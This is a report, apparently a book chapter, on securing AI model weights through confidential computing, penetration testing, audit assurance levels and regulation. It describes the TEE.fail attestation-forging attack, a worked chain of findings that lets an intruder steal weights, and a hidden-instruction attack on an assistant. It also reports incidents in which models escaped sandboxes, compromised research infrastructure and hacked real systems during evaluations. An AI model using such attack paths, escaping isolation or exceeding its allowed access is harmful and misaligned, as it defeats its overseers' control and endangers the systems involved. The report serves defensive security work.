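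Apple's Private Cloud Compute, introduced in 2024, handles AI requests that are too demanding for an Apple device and uses attestation to protect customers' data. Apple lists each production version of the server software in a public log, and a customer's device encrypts its request so that only servers running a listed version can read it. The servers delete the data after answering, and Apple left out the remote login tools that would let its staff look inside. Outside researchers can inspect the published software, so customers don't have to rely entirely on Apple's claims.

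Anthropic and Irregular, then called Pattern Labs, published a design in June 2025 that aims to protect both prompts and weights. Most of the serving software handles only encrypted data. A small loader program in a protected virtual machine decrypts the data just before passing it to the accelerator, and the loader accepts only signed programs. Because the loader is small, reviewers can examine it far more thoroughly than a whole inference server. The design can work with accelerators that lack built-in confidential computing, but its security then depends on how well the virtual machine isolates them.

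### TEE.fail and the manufacturers' replies

In October 2025, researchers from Georgia Tech, Purdue University and the company Synkhronix published TEE.fail, an attack on confidential computing in Intel and AMD servers. They placed a device costing less than $1,000 between the processor and its DDR5 memory and observed the encrypted data passing through. The processors encrypted the same data at the same memory address identically each time, so repeated patterns revealed information about secrets. The researchers recovered attestation keys and could then forge statements that a machine was secure. Two attacks published a few weeks earlier, Battering RAM and WireTap, had targeted older DDR4 memory.

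The forged statements also undermined NVIDIA's confidential computing, because its GPUs rely partly on the processor beside them. Someone could claim that a model was running in a protected area when it was not. TEE.fail didn't test Apple's servers, which use different chips.

Intel and AMD replied that their products were not designed to stop such physical attacks, and AMD planned no fix. Their position is reasonable for many customers. The attacker needs both physical access to the machine and administrator control of it, so a remote intruder can't use the method. Stronger memory encryption would also use extra memory and slow the machine down.

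But companies often buy confidential computing so that they don't have to trust the data centre's operator, and a dishonest operator has both kinds of access. Because of the attack, if a developer's weights sit in another company's cloud, the technician from the argument over Anthropic's policy is again one of the people who might steal them.

A stolen attestation key works anywhere, so a thief could buy a server, extract its key at home and use it to impersonate a secure machine. A company can guard against this by recording the identity of every processor it installs and having the key service refuse all others. Testers can test this control by requesting the key that decrypts the weights from a genuine, fully updated machine that isn't on the list. The list won't stop someone who attacks a listed machine inside the data centre, so the company still needs locked racks, cameras and two people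 present for repairs.

### Weight enclaves at SL5

The draft SL5 standard by Thiergart and colleagues combines most of these measures in "weight enclaves". These are small, isolated networks for systems that need direct access to the most valuable models, including systems for training, answering requests and interpretability research. Each enclave occupies a single site and has no network connection to any other enclave. Hardware limits how fast data can leave it, so the limit should hold even if every alarm fails.

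Only tested and signed code can run inside an enclave, and nobody can type in new code and run it on the spot. Research experiments designed by a model run in a confined environment elsewhere on the SL5 network. To stay under the cap on outgoing data, an enclave can send out a summary of its results without the model's intermediate reasoning. Larger transfers have to be made on encrypted storage devices, which could make it impractical to train one model across several sites.

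Thiergart and colleagues don't give a number for the cap. Their approach assumes that the weights are much larger than the output the company needs, and they say other controls would be needed if that stopped being true. Brown and colleagues' compression results make this assumption less safe.

The accelerators would also need features that current products lack. Each would have to keep the host computer out of its memory, encrypt its traffic with other accelerators, resist physical tampering and check the signature on every piece of code. Thiergart and colleagues note that NVIDIA's Blackwell chips still rely on the host's processor for memory isolation and code checks, and that commercial products aren't designed to withstand physical attacks. TEE.fail showed how much those two gaps can matter in combination.

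They also describe an attack that signatures can't prevent. An attacker who controls the host might run several approved operations, each harmless on its own, in an order that leaks data. Current accelerators have no defence against this. The chip's firmware could accept operations only in an approved sequence, as in Ascend-CC, a 2024 research design. Another option is to merge many small operations into a few large ones that reviewers have checked. That wouldn't need the manufacturer's help, but would make the software harder to write. Thiergart and colleagues don't know whether either approach will work for all the usual tasks, or whether suitable accelerators will arrive in time.

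For public services at SL5, RAND proposes a device modelled on the hardware security module, a tamper-resistant box that banks and others use to hold secret keys. The device would store the weights, answer requests and perform limited fine-tuning, but have no function for releasing the weights. RAND knew of no such device in 2024, and many design questions remained, including how to copy a model to thousands of devices when demand rises.

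In a May 2025 talk on data-centre security, Lisa Thiergart estimated that most frontier developers were between SL2 and SL3. She listed several unsolved problems, including whether a company at SL5 could keep running its model for users or would have to shut that service down.

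## Rating, repairing and retesting what was found

A company whose security is between SL2 and SL3 should expect a test to find more weaknesses than its engineers can repair at once. The engineers need to know what to repair first, how to repair it and how to check that the repair worked. A report entry such as "service account has excessive permissions (medium)" gives them none of this information.

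### What a usable finding contains

Suppose the two testers at the 80-person company discover that jobs on its overnight scheduler, which compiles usage reports, can read the private weights. They might record it like this:

| Part | Example |
|---|---|
| Starting access | Ability to run a job on the scheduler |
| Conditions | Scheduler version and settings as of 12 November; works at any hour |
| Evidence | The commands and their times, the text of the marker file beside the weights, and the storage log's record of the read |
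| Consequence | Anyone who can run a job can read the complete weights |
| Cause | The template for new service accounts grants read access to all storage |
| Repair | Limit this account to the usage logs, correct the template, and review other accounts made from it |
| Confirmation | Run the same job again, which storage should refuse, and check that the usage reports still arrive |

The report should explain the cause of each finding, which is easy to leave out. For example, if a template gives new accounts too much access and engineers correct only one account, the template will give the next one the same access. The evidence should let a sceptical engineer repeat the attack, but it shouldn't include working keys or real customers' data, since many people may read the report.

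Findings about a misled model need the same detail. Allahbakhsh and colleagues consider "the model was fooled" too vague. The repair may require several changes. For example, if a hidden instruction makes an assistant close a security ticket, the company might filter retrieved text, narrow the assistant's permissions and require a person to confirm closures.

### Why a score for one flaw can mislead

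A base severity score describes one flaw without regard to the company's other weaknesses. The score can be far too high for a particular company. FedRAMP's *Vulnerability Evaluation and Reporting* (2026) notes that most traditional flaws found by scanners are unlikely to be exploitable. The score can also be too low. The three Triton flaws together gave an outsider control of a server, although none was rated critical.

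FedRAMP requires cloud providers to assess each flaw in context. Suggested factors include the importance of the affected systems, the privileges an attacker would gain, and how the flaw interacts with others, especially those only partly mitigated. Providers must also decide whether data from the internet can trigger the flaw, even on a machine with no internet connection. A flaw in a program that converts customers' uploaded documents could qualify, because an attacker can upload a hostile file.

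FedRAMP's impact scale, which runs from N0 to N5, is less suitable for a developer with private weights because it measures harm to the federal agencies that use a service. Those agencies might barely notice a theft of the weights, so a developer that used only this scale could give its worst outcome a low rating. The developer needs a separate rating for harm to itself and the public.

### Three moderate findings on one path

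The scheduler's service account looks like a moderate problem if only a few trusted engineers can run jobs. But the testers also made two other findings:

| Finding | Why it seems moderate alone | What an intruder gains |
|---|---|---|
| Exposed internal interface: the scheduler accepts jobs without a login from any machine on the internal network | Nobody can reach it directly from the internet | A way to run a job from the document converter |
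| Broad service account: the jobs can read all storage | An intruder must first be able to run a job | The weights |
| Unwatched network route: the scheduler can send data to any internet address, and nobody monitors the amount | It exposes no data by itself | A way to send the weights out |

An intruder who took over the document converter, perhaps with a malicious upload, could use all three weaknesses to steal the weights. Averaging the three scores would still give "moderate". The testers should instead record the path as a separate finding and rate it by where it starts and what the intruder gets.

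They also notice a second path. A thief with a stolen engineer's account can run jobs through the normal login and then use the same service account and network route. The company estimates the cost of each repair, with these invented figures:

| Repair | Engineer-days | Path from the converter | Path from an engineer's account |
|---|---:|---|---|
| Require a login for every job | 4 | Broken | Still open |
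| Remove the service account's access to the weights | 1 | Broken | Broken |
| Restrict and monitor the network route | 9 | Broken, unless there is another way out | The same |

Removing the account's access to the weights takes the least work and is the only repair that reliably breaks both paths. With a longer list of findings, the company would look for the set of repairs that takes the least work while removing at least one necessary step from every known path. A person can do this for three findings, but a company with hundreds will need a script.

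The other two repairs are still worth making, because a later mistake could restore the account's access and RAND's SL3 requires a second layer that would hold if the first failed. But these repairs can wait longer once the paths are broken.

### Reporting an attack that works only sometimes

Some attacks, including most attempts to mislead a model, depend partly on chance. Testers should therefore report the number of attempts and successes, along with the model version, settings and other recorded conditions. "Three of 60 attempts" is more informative than "5 per cent" because readers can use the counts to estimate the uncertainty. Three successes in 60 are compatible with a true rate of about 1 to 14 per cent.

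If every attempt fails, the testers can still give an upper bound. The reasoning is the same as for a clean sample of approvals. After *n* independent failures, they can say with 95 per cent confidence that the success rate is below

1 − 0.05^(1/*n*), or roughly 3/*n*.

An attacker may be able to try many more times than the testers did, so the report should also show what that bound allows:

| Attempts, all failed | Highest plausible success rate | Chance of a success in 100 tries at that rate |
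|---:|---:|---:|
| 20 | 14% | Over 99% |
| 59 | 5% | 99% |
| 300 | 1% | 63% |
| 5,840 | 0.05% | 5% |

Fifty-nine failed attacks therefore provide little assurance if an attacker can retry freely. Few companies will pay for 5,840 attempts, and it is usually cheaper to have ordinary software block the harmful action regardless of the model's output.

The formula also assumes that the attempts are independent. With the model's randomness turned off, 59 runs of one prompt provide little more evidence than one run. The bound applies only to the attacks the testers tried, so a better-written prompt might succeed far more often.

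Allahbakhsh and colleagues propose five outcomes for such tests:

- confirmed penetration
- conditional penetration, which needs particular settings or permissions
- susceptibility, where an attacker can influence the model but hasn't violated an objective
- ordinary model failure, with no feasible attack behind it
- no penetration observed under the stated assumptions

These labels would help a manager send the fourth kind of result to the team responsible for the model's quality and keep it off the security team's list.

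### Is 21 days still fast enough?

For software that outsiders can reach, RAND's 21-day limit for installing updates at SL2 now looks too long. In the third quarter of 2026, 71% of vulnerability exploitation started within a week of disclosure, according to figures from the security firm Rapid7 (Pogorelec, 2026). A company that took the full 21 days would still be exposed when most of those attacks began. Even SL3's seven-day limit for critical updates could be too long.

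A patching deadline doesn't help against attacks that come before the patch. *M-Trends 2026* (Kutscher, 2026) estimates the mean time to exploitation at minus seven days, based on 2025 investigations by Google's security firm Mandiant. Moses (2026) reports that Amazon's decoy machines recorded an attempt to exploit the PHP2Shell flaw on 17 October, four days before the flaw was publicly disclosed. AI agents may make such early attacks more common. *AIs Compress Exploit Timeline* (Schneier, 2026) quotes a blogger whose agents could find a flaw before the public patch, from a rough idea of what it was about.

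But these figures cover only exploited flaws. Rapid7 (2026) counted 146 newly disclosed flaws with severity scores of 7 or more and confirmed exploitation in 2025, up from 71 the year before. These are a small fraction of the tens of thousands of flaws published each year. Treating every update as an emergency would take engineers away from the few urgent ones.

Most organisations don't meet even the 21-day limit. The news site CyberScoop reports that the median time to patch a flaw fully rose from 32 days to 43 among the more than 13,000 organisations Verizon studied. *Exploited Flaws Typically Take Three Months to Patch, Moody's Finds* (Poireault, 2026) gives a median of 87 days for flaws that attackers were known to be exploiting. The two studies probably measured different things, but neither is evidence that a stricter deadline would work without more staff or fewer updates to install.

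The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency chose to hurry a few repairs and postpone many others. In June, CISA (2026) ordered federal agencies to set deadlines by four criteria: whether attackers are known to exploit the flaw, whether the machine is publicly exposed, whether attackers can automate the attack, and how much control it gives them. CERT/CC's *How to Use the CISA Response Timeline SSVC Decision Tree* lists all 16 combinations. These are the deadlines for flaws that give an attacker total control:

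| Flaw and machine | Attack can be automated | Attack can't be automated |
|---|---|---|
| Known exploitation, publicly exposed | 3 days, plus a check for intruders | 3 days, plus a check for intruders |
| Known exploitation, not exposed | 3 days, plus a check for intruders | 14 days |
| No known exploitation, publicly exposed | 3 days | 14 days |
| No known exploitation, not exposed | 60 days | Next major upgrade |

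According to CyberScoop's *CISA directive orders agencies to prioritize vulnerability patching in a new way*, only 1 per cent of the flaws at one large agency fell into the three-day group, and 60 per cent could wait for the next upgrade. Tod Beardsley, who used to run CISA's list of exploited flaws, expects three-day deadlines to be more common than the 1 per cent figure suggests and doubts that more than 100 agencies can meet them.

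CISA's table would rank the scheduler's flaw too low. If the missing login were a catalogued flaw, it would fall in the bottom row, and the company could leave it unfixed for 60 days or longer even though the testers had used it to reach the weights. Advice from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre has a similar weakness. Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Warns of an AI-Fuelled "Vulnerability Patch Wave"* reports that the centre advises patching outward-facing devices first and then working inwards. That is a good default when a company knows nothing else, but a path that testers have followed should take priority.

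The 80-person company could set its own deadlines by what the testers achieved:

| What the testers found | Reduce the danger within | Finish the repair within |
|---|---|---|
| A path to the weights or customers' data from the internet or a customer account | The same day | 3 days |
| Such a path from an employee's account or one compromised machine | 2 days | 14 days |
| An exploitable flaw with no known path to either | 7 days | 21 days |
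| A flaw that nobody could exploit in this environment | – | Next upgrade |

The third row keeps RAND's figure of 21 days. Any flaw that attackers are already exploiting elsewhere should move up at least one row, even if the testers never used it.

### Reducing the danger before the repair

FedRAMP's *Vulnerability Detection and Response* (2026) distinguishes mitigation, which reduces a flaw's risk, from remediation, which removes the flaw. FedRAMP recommends timeframes ranging from 12 hours to 192 days after evaluation and stresses that these are maximums. Within the applicable timeframe, the provider should at least lower the flaw's impact rating, and the longer timeframe for the lower rating then applies. The rules become mandatory on 7 December 2026, with a grace period until 7 March 2027 (FedRAMP, 2026).

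Mitigations for an inference server might include closing a port, disabling an optional feature, removing a permission or lowering an egress limit. These measures are especially useful when no patch exists yet. They need testing too, because a filter that blocks the testers' file may let through a slightly different one.

Neither measure removes an intruder who got in earlier. Intruders in Mandiant's 2025 investigations went undetected for a median of 14 days, but Kutscher gives 122 days both for espionage cases and for those involving North Korean IT workers. If the scheduler has accepted jobs without a login since March and the company keeps logs for only 90 days, the company can't find out in November whether anyone used the path in spring. The finding should therefore include how long the weakness existed and which logs still cover that time.

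### Retesting the repair

Someone other than the engineer who made the repair should repeat the original attack from the same starting access, then try variations. Researchers found ways around the first fixes for both NVIDIA's container toolkit and SAP's AI service. In the scheduler example, the retest should cover both paths to the weights.

One successful check on one machine isn't enough to confirm a fix. A script can confirm the new setting on every server, and engineers should rebuild one server from its template and test it again, because a flaw left in the template may return with the next release.

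An attack that works only sometimes needs more attempts at the retest. If it originally succeeded 5 per cent of the time and the repair did nothing, there would still be about a 21 per cent chance (0.95³⁰) that 30 attempts would all fail.

The company's plan for 40 tester-days left no time for retesting. When it signs the contract, it should reserve two or three days for retesting about a month after the report. Otherwise, the testers may be busy elsewhere, and the company will be tempted to accept its engineers' word that the fixes work.

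### Accepting a risk for a limited time

Some repairs cost too much or depend on a supplier. FedRAMP requires providers to classify a flaw as "accepted", and explain why, if they haven't removed or fully mitigated it within 192 days of evaluating it or already know they won't. The required record doesn't include an owner or an expiry date. Without these, a provider could use a hurried explanation to justify the same flaw for years.

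The owner should be a manager who would have to answer for the loss and can pay for the repair. For example, the head of infrastructure might accept the scheduler's unmonitored network route until 31 March 2027, on condition that its service account can't read the weights. If someone restores that access in January, the acceptance should lapse immediately, because the path to the weights is open again.

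### Changes that call for a new test

A yearly test can come 11 months too late. FedRAMP recommends automatic checks on samples of anything new or significantly changed, and some changes also deserve a few days of a tester's time:

| Change | What to test |
|---|---|
| New inference server, or a major new version | Open ports, logins, and separation between customers |
| New hosting partner | Who can reach the machines, and where copies of the weights are |
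| New class of agent, such as one that can change code | Its permissions, its routes to the weights, and its response to hidden instructions |
| New kind of output, such as video | Whether the egress limit still slows a theft |
| Break-in at the company or a supplier | The route the intruder used, and similar routes elsewhere |

The testers can concentrate on the changed part and its connections. They should also recheck any accepted risk that depended on the old arrangement.

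### Signs of a poor assessment

A report that lists 300 flaws with their published scores but describes no attempt to exploit them is a vulnerability scan. It may be a good one, but the company shouldn't pay for it as a penetration test or describe it to customers as one.

A report that records only successful attacks is a subtler warning sign, because the reader can't tell whether the separation between customers withstood two days of attacks or was never tested. A buyer can ask the testers to describe three attacks that failed and what stopped them. Testers who did the work should be able to answer from their logs in a few minutes.

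Testing the same systems every year makes results easy to compare, but a company that reuses its 2024 list will probably leave out the agents, storage and hosting partners it has added since. It can keep a fixed core of systems for comparison and choose the rest again each year.

When a repair ticket is marked closed without a retest, the company is usually to blame. FedRAMP requires providers to treat failures in their process for finding and repairing flaws as vulnerabilities too. By that rule, the unverified ticket is a new finding and needs an owner and a deadline like any other.

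## What a report lets outsiders conclude

A customer of the 80-person company won't see its repair tickets. If the customer asks about security, it will probably get a certificate and a short letter. Suppose the main part of the letter is this:

> An independent firm carried out a penetration test of our platform in November 2026. We have resolved all high-severity findings.

Both sentences could be true even if a thief could still steal the weights. The path from the document converter to the weights ran through three findings that each looked moderate, so a company that assesses each finding separately had no high-severity finding to resolve. "Our platform" may also exclude the training cluster, which holds the same weights. The customer can conclude only that an outside tester attacked some of the company's systems in November.

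### What each document supports

| What the outsider has | What it supports | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| ISO 27001 certificate | The company has a process for managing security within the stated scope | Whether an attacker could reach the weights |
| SOC 2 Type 2 report | The listed controls worked over the stated period, apart from any exceptions | Systems outside the description, and attacks that nobody tried |
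| Penetration-test letter | Testers attacked certain systems on certain dates | Often the findings, and anything that has changed since |
| The company's own account | What the company claims to do | Whether anybody outside has checked |
| An outside assessor's published report | The assessor's conclusions, given the access it had | Whatever the company withheld or asked the assessor to remove |

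A customer can learn much more by asking a few questions:

- **Scope:** Which systems did the testers attack, which did the company exclude, and where else are there copies of the weights or of customers' documents?
- **Date:** When did the testing end, and what has the company added or replaced since?
- **Access:** How many days did the testers have, where did they start, and did they see the source code?
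- **Open findings:** What remains unrepaired at any severity, who accepted the risk, and until when? Did anyone retest the repairs?
- **Independence:** Who chose and paid the testers, and could the company edit their report?

The 80-person company could answer all of these questions on one page without helping an intruder. For example, it could say that it has accepted one moderate finding until 31 March 2027, without describing the unmonitored network route. The customer should also ask the testing firm to send its summary directly, which makes it harder for the company to leave out an unfavorable paragraph.

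Besides checking whether each company is secure, an insurer should ask which software the company uses, because a single flaw could produce 100 claims in a week if 100 insured companies run the same inference server. A regulator that can demand the full report and the testers' logs should do so, because it would learn little more from a summary letter than a customer would.

### What AI companies disclose about their tests

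According to Anthropic's 2025 account of its ASL-3 protections, outside audits improved the design of these protections, and outside penetration testers looked for weaknesses that could expose the model weights. Anthropic also required partners that hosted its models to have penetration testing, which is relevant to the argument over cloud providers' staff. But it didn't publish what the testers found or what access they started with, so a reader can't tell whether anyone tried to take the weights from inside a partner's data centre.

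The Frontier Governance Framework (OpenAI, 28 May 2026) lists red teaming, penetration tests, vulnerability scans, SOC 2 Type II audits and ISO 27001 certification as assurance for OpenAI's security controls, but gives no results from any of them. In answers to a reporting scheme run by the OECD, an intergovernmental organisation, OpenAI wrote that red-team assessments "may" take place periodically or after changes to infrastructure or code, which does not commit the company to running any this year.

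The framework also described models as running in sandboxes, with outgoing traffic restricted by default. The isolation failed less than two months later, in the Hugging Face break-in, when the models also compromised parts of OpenAI's own research infrastructure. The description may have been accurate, but it gave outsiders no way to judge how well the isolation would hold. A summary of a serious attempt to break the isolation might have helped them judge that.

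Brundage and colleagues reviewed policies from other large developers, including Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI, Microsoft and Amazon, and judged that they fully included information security. But a policy can include security as a target or as a claim about existing protection. In 2025, Google DeepMind's safety framework recommended protection in line with RAND's security levels, while xAI's described its security as sufficient to stop a motivated thief without state backing. A customer could ask Google which of the tests that RAND lists for the relevant level it has carried out, and ask xAI who has tried and failed to steal its models.

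### Four levels of assurance

The January 2026 proposal by Brundage and colleagues would let auditors state how much confidence their conclusions deserve. It has four AI Assurance Levels (AALs). The costs are loose estimates, which the proposal gives "with very high uncertainty":

| Level | Duration | Main access | Estimated cost | What auditors could still miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months | The model through its public-style interface; some internal documents; key staff | $300,000 to $600,000 | Differences between documents and practice; undisclosed systems |
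| AAL-2, moderate | Months | Some model internals; security documents; records of past incidents; staff in several departments | $1 million or more | Problems in systems they didn't sample; sophisticated fraud |
| AAL-3, high | Several years | Full model internals; any system, process or decision; internal messages about safety and security | Several million dollars a year | Deception that also compromises the monitoring |
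| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | Tamper-evident records; inspections at short notice; several independent teams | Several million dollars a year | Completely new ways to evade checks |

Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 for frontier AI in general and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. In January they expected AAL-2 to become practical by the middle of 2026. They thought AAL-3 might be possible in early 2027 and AAL-4 in late 2027, if serious investment began soon.

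For someone worried about stolen weights, the step from AAL-1 to AAL-2 matters most. An AAL-1 auditor mostly queries the model and largely relies on the company's word for everything else. Under the proposal, AAL-2 is the first level at which auditors should catch basic security control failures. A developer could therefore pass an AAL-1 audit even if half its staff could copy the weights.

The proposal calls this mistake a "boundary mismatch". A company may protect its public interface well, with logins, rate limits and abuse monitoring, while leaving its weight storage or internal code comparatively exposed. An auditor who checked only the interface would have examined the less important boundary.

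The proposal borrows from penetration testing, among other older fields. Penetration testers improvise their attacks instead of following a checklist, and they often work with the company on repairs instead of giving a single pass or fail. Brundage and colleagues want these attacks to be a core part of security audits. At AAL-4, the testers would also attack the audit's own monitoring.

If a company cooperates with its auditors and repairs everything before they publish, the conclusion describes the repaired system, and readers may never learn that, for example, a tester reached the model weights on the second day. Customers would benefit from knowing this, because a company that needed an outsider to find one such path may well have others. Auditors could report how many serious paths they found and how long each had been open, without explaining how to follow them.

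The form of the proposal's sample conclusions is worth copying even for a small test. One begins "Within our three-week evaluation using API access", so readers know how long the auditors had and what access they had. The 80-person company's testers might write, "In eight tester-days, starting from an ordinary customer account, we could not read another customer's documents", which would be far more useful to a customer than "no critical issues".

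### How much access OpenAI's assessors have

OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published in November 2026, names four outside organisations that will examine the company's work from the inside: Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. They will evaluate OpenAI's safeguards, monitoring and model alignment. OpenAI's protocols cover a secure on-site environment, disputes, conflicts of interest and cooling-off periods.

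Critics thought the access fell short of what OpenAI had promised. According to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), chief executive Sam Altman spoke in September of "employee-like access". Sydney Von Arx, who founded the research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four seemed able to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal Slack messages. If an employee who isn't on an approved list contacts Apollo, Apollo has to involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation.

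OpenAI replied that no standards for this kind of assessment exist yet, that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen the relationships. That fairly describes a pilot, but AAL-2 requires interviews across several departments, and AAL-3 requires continuous access to relevant internal messages. By Von Arx's account, the programme doesn't meet the AAL-3 requirement, and it may not meet the AAL-2 requirement for two of the assessors.

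Customers should also notice what these assessments cover, because METR could report that OpenAI monitors its agents well without anyone having tried to copy the model weights from storage. Some of the work OpenAI wants from assessors is closer to a penetration test. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that this work includes authorised testing, under realistic conditions, of how agents interact with access controls and sandboxes.

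### Objections to deeper audits

An AAL-2 audit might cost $1 million or more, about the budget RAND assumes for an OC3 attacker's whole operation. Brundage and colleagues say that automation may reduce the price and that companies should use the higher levels only where an undetected error would do great harm. They also concede that if only some developers pay for audits, the careful ones bear a cost that their rivals avoid. The proposal covers only companies that develop frontier models, so the 80-person company wouldn't have to pay for an audit, but it would depend on the audit of any frontier developer whose model it resold.

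An auditor with deep access to several developers is an attractive target for theft and might carry one company's ideas to another. Hurel and colleagues describe how developers therefore restrict access, which leaves evaluators without the information they need. The usual proposals for reducing these risks borrow from other industries. When one company considers buying another, a small "clean team" may study confidential records in an isolated room while staying out of decisions where that knowledge would create a conflict. AI auditors could likewise work on the developer's premises and machines, with each team seeing only part of the system.

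Outside tests can also do direct harm. Eduard Kovacs, an editor at SecurityWeek, writes that Anthropic and Meta both reported incidents in which their models hacked real systems during cybersecurity evaluations, all tied to testing by Irregular. These incidents are a good reason to put the same limits on auditors' test systems that a company would put on a testing agent. They are a weaker reason to refuse outside testers altogether, since OpenAI had a similar accident in its own evaluations.

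A full audit needs expertise in AI evaluation, computer security and corporate governance, and few organisations have all three. Brundage and colleagues suggest that a lead auditor hire specialists and that an accreditation scheme check their competence. Independence is harder to arrange in such a small field. Evaluators often rely on developers' goodwill for access and sometimes on their money. Three of OpenAI's four assessors also employ people who helped write the proposal, so those assessors could gain work from it.

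A developer can hire an ordinary security firm to test weight storage, build pipelines and service accounts now, and bring in rarer specialists later. The shortage of those specialists is therefore a poor reason not to test the production environment.

An assurance level may give outsiders false comfort. The proposal by Brundage and colleagues cites Enron, which collapsed despite its audited accounts, and the Boeing 737 MAX disasters, to which excessive self-certification contributed. Financial auditors also face an "expectations gap", because the public believes an audit rules out fraud, while auditors promise much less. Brundage and colleagues hope that explicit levels, stated assumptions and automatic expiry will narrow the gap. These measures probably will for an insurer with expert staff. But a buyer who already ignores the scope of a SOC 2 report may ignore an assurance level too, unless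 the purchase contract names the minimum level and requires a new audit when the old one lapses.

### Who decides what the public reads

Companies have a good reason to delay publication, since a list of open findings could help an intruder, and even a repaired flaw may reveal how the rest of the system works. Under the principles Constantin describes, developers would get time to fix findings before assessors publish and could ask for redactions.

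A company can use confidentiality to remove something merely embarrassing. METR (2025), which evaluates AI models, described OpenAI's review of one of its posts before publication. The post had compared OpenAI's published paper with an earlier draft of that paper while discussing how the company had responded to one of METR's recommendations. OpenAI considered the earlier draft confidential and asked METR to remove the reference to it. METR did so, left its conclusions unchanged and told readers about the edit, but readers still lost a piece of evidence about how OpenAI responds to criticism.

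For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, participating companies approved which non-public information METR could disclose. This probably persuades companies to share more in private, but it also means that readers can't take the omission of a subject as a good sign.

Publishing findings helps other companies as well as customers, because companies can learn about a mistake without having to discover it themselves. The developers of several inference servers had copied the same unsafe messaging code, and operators could search for it because researchers had published the pattern. Irregular has also begun to release detailed reports on why its testing incidents occurred.

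A workable rule would let a company withhold addresses, credentials and the steps of an attack, and delay the rest for a fixed period while it fixes the problems. The company shouldn't be allowed to remove the scope, the testers' overall conclusion or the number of open findings, and the report should mark every redaction. Brundage and colleagues would give the full version to the board and executives, and in some cases to regulators. The full version would be especially useful where managers have seen only their own security team's summary.

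### Duties to describe security and duties to test it

A law can require a company to publish its security practices without requiring anyone to check them. Brundage and colleagues count information security as fully included in the European, Californian and New York rules, but the requirements differ.

| Rules | Duty to secure or describe | Duty to test |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and code of practice | Adequate cybersecurity for the most capable general-purpose models | The code calls for outside reviews and red-teaming, but companies may use equivalent measures |
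| California's SB 53 | Publish a framework and follow it | No general duty to hire penetration testers |
| New York's RAISE Act, from 1 January 2027 | Similar to California's | Similar to California's |
| US defence procurement | Security requirements in contracts | Outside assessment for many contractors that hold sensitive government information |

The EU AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk" to protect both the model and its physical infrastructure. They can show compliance by following a voluntary code of practice. Signatories commit to specify which attackers they intend to stop, including insiders and outsiders without state backing, and to adopt safeguards that meet this goal. The code's assurance measures include independent security reviews, red-teaming and, where appropriate, bug bounties. Signatories give the EU's AI Office their full framework,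 but the public may get only a summary. When the code opened in 2025, Meta declined to sign it and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security.

OpenAI's framework serves as its public summary under the code, and the headings of its security table closely follow those in the code's appendix. A reader who compares several companies' summaries may find them reassuringly similar because the companies are all responding to the same list.

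SB 53 requires large frontier developers to publish a framework describing how they secure unreleased model weights and use third parties to assess catastrophic risks. An earlier version of the bill would have required outside audits from 2030, but legislators removed that provision. Developers must still follow their published frameworks and can face penalties of up to $1 million per violation. If OpenAI stopped penetration testing altogether, it could be breaking its own framework. But because vague promises are easier to keep, developers have a legal reason to write "penetration testing" without saying how often they do it or on which systems.

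Defence customers can demand evidence before they sign a contract. In the defence authorisation act for 2026, Congress told the Pentagon to develop physical security and cybersecurity requirements for the AI it buys and to include them in its contracts. The Pentagon's certification programme, CMMC, is already phasing in outside assessments of contractors, and its highest level includes yearly penetration tests. These assessments cover systems that hold the government's information, so a developer that serves the Pentagon from a separate network could pass even if the same model's weights are also stored on a less secure commercial network.

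In early December 2026, Congress also had before it three major proposals for regulating frontier AI, none yet law, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026). OpenAI has asked governments to require developers and inference providers to secure the systems they control. Such a requirement could cover companies like the 80-person one, which the Californian law doesn't cover. But unless it also required testing, it might lead to more descriptions that outsiders can't check.

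### How authorities oversee tests of European banks

Under the EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which has applied since January 2025, authorities select important financial firms that must undergo threat-led penetration testing, normally at least once every three years. The testing procedure builds on TIBER-EU, a framework the European Central Bank first published in 2018.

The bank still hires and pays the testers, but the authority validates the scope and follows the test from preparation to closure. Afterwards the testers and defenders go through the attack together, and the bank gives the authority a summary of the findings and a repair plan. The authority then issues an attestation that the test met the requirements, which other countries' authorities can accept instead of ordering their own test.

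| | Typical voluntary test of an AI company | Supervised test of a European bank |
|---|---|---|
| Who settles the scope | The company, with its testers | The bank, with the authority's approval |
| Who chooses the testers | The company | The bank, under legal rules on skill and independence |
| Who can require a test | Usually only a customer with a strong contract | The authority |
| Who sees the findings | The company, and anyone it chooses | The bank and its authorities |

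An outsider who sees only the attestation can be fairly sure that the bank didn't leave its payment system out of the test to get a clean report, and that somebody with legal powers has read the repair plan. The letter from the 80-person company supports neither conclusion. Even the attestation doesn't show that the bank kept the testers out, and they may have reached the payment system on the third day.

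Copying this system for AI would require supervisors who understand model-serving infrastructure, and they would have to come from the same small pool of people as the auditors. Some AI companies may be tested under the existing system first, because a bank's test can include an outside supplier that the bank relies on for a critical function. Several banks can share one test if separate tests would endanger the supplier's other customers. For example, a financial supervisor could examine the scope of a test that includes the company hosting a bank's fraud-check model before any AI regulator asks for such a test.
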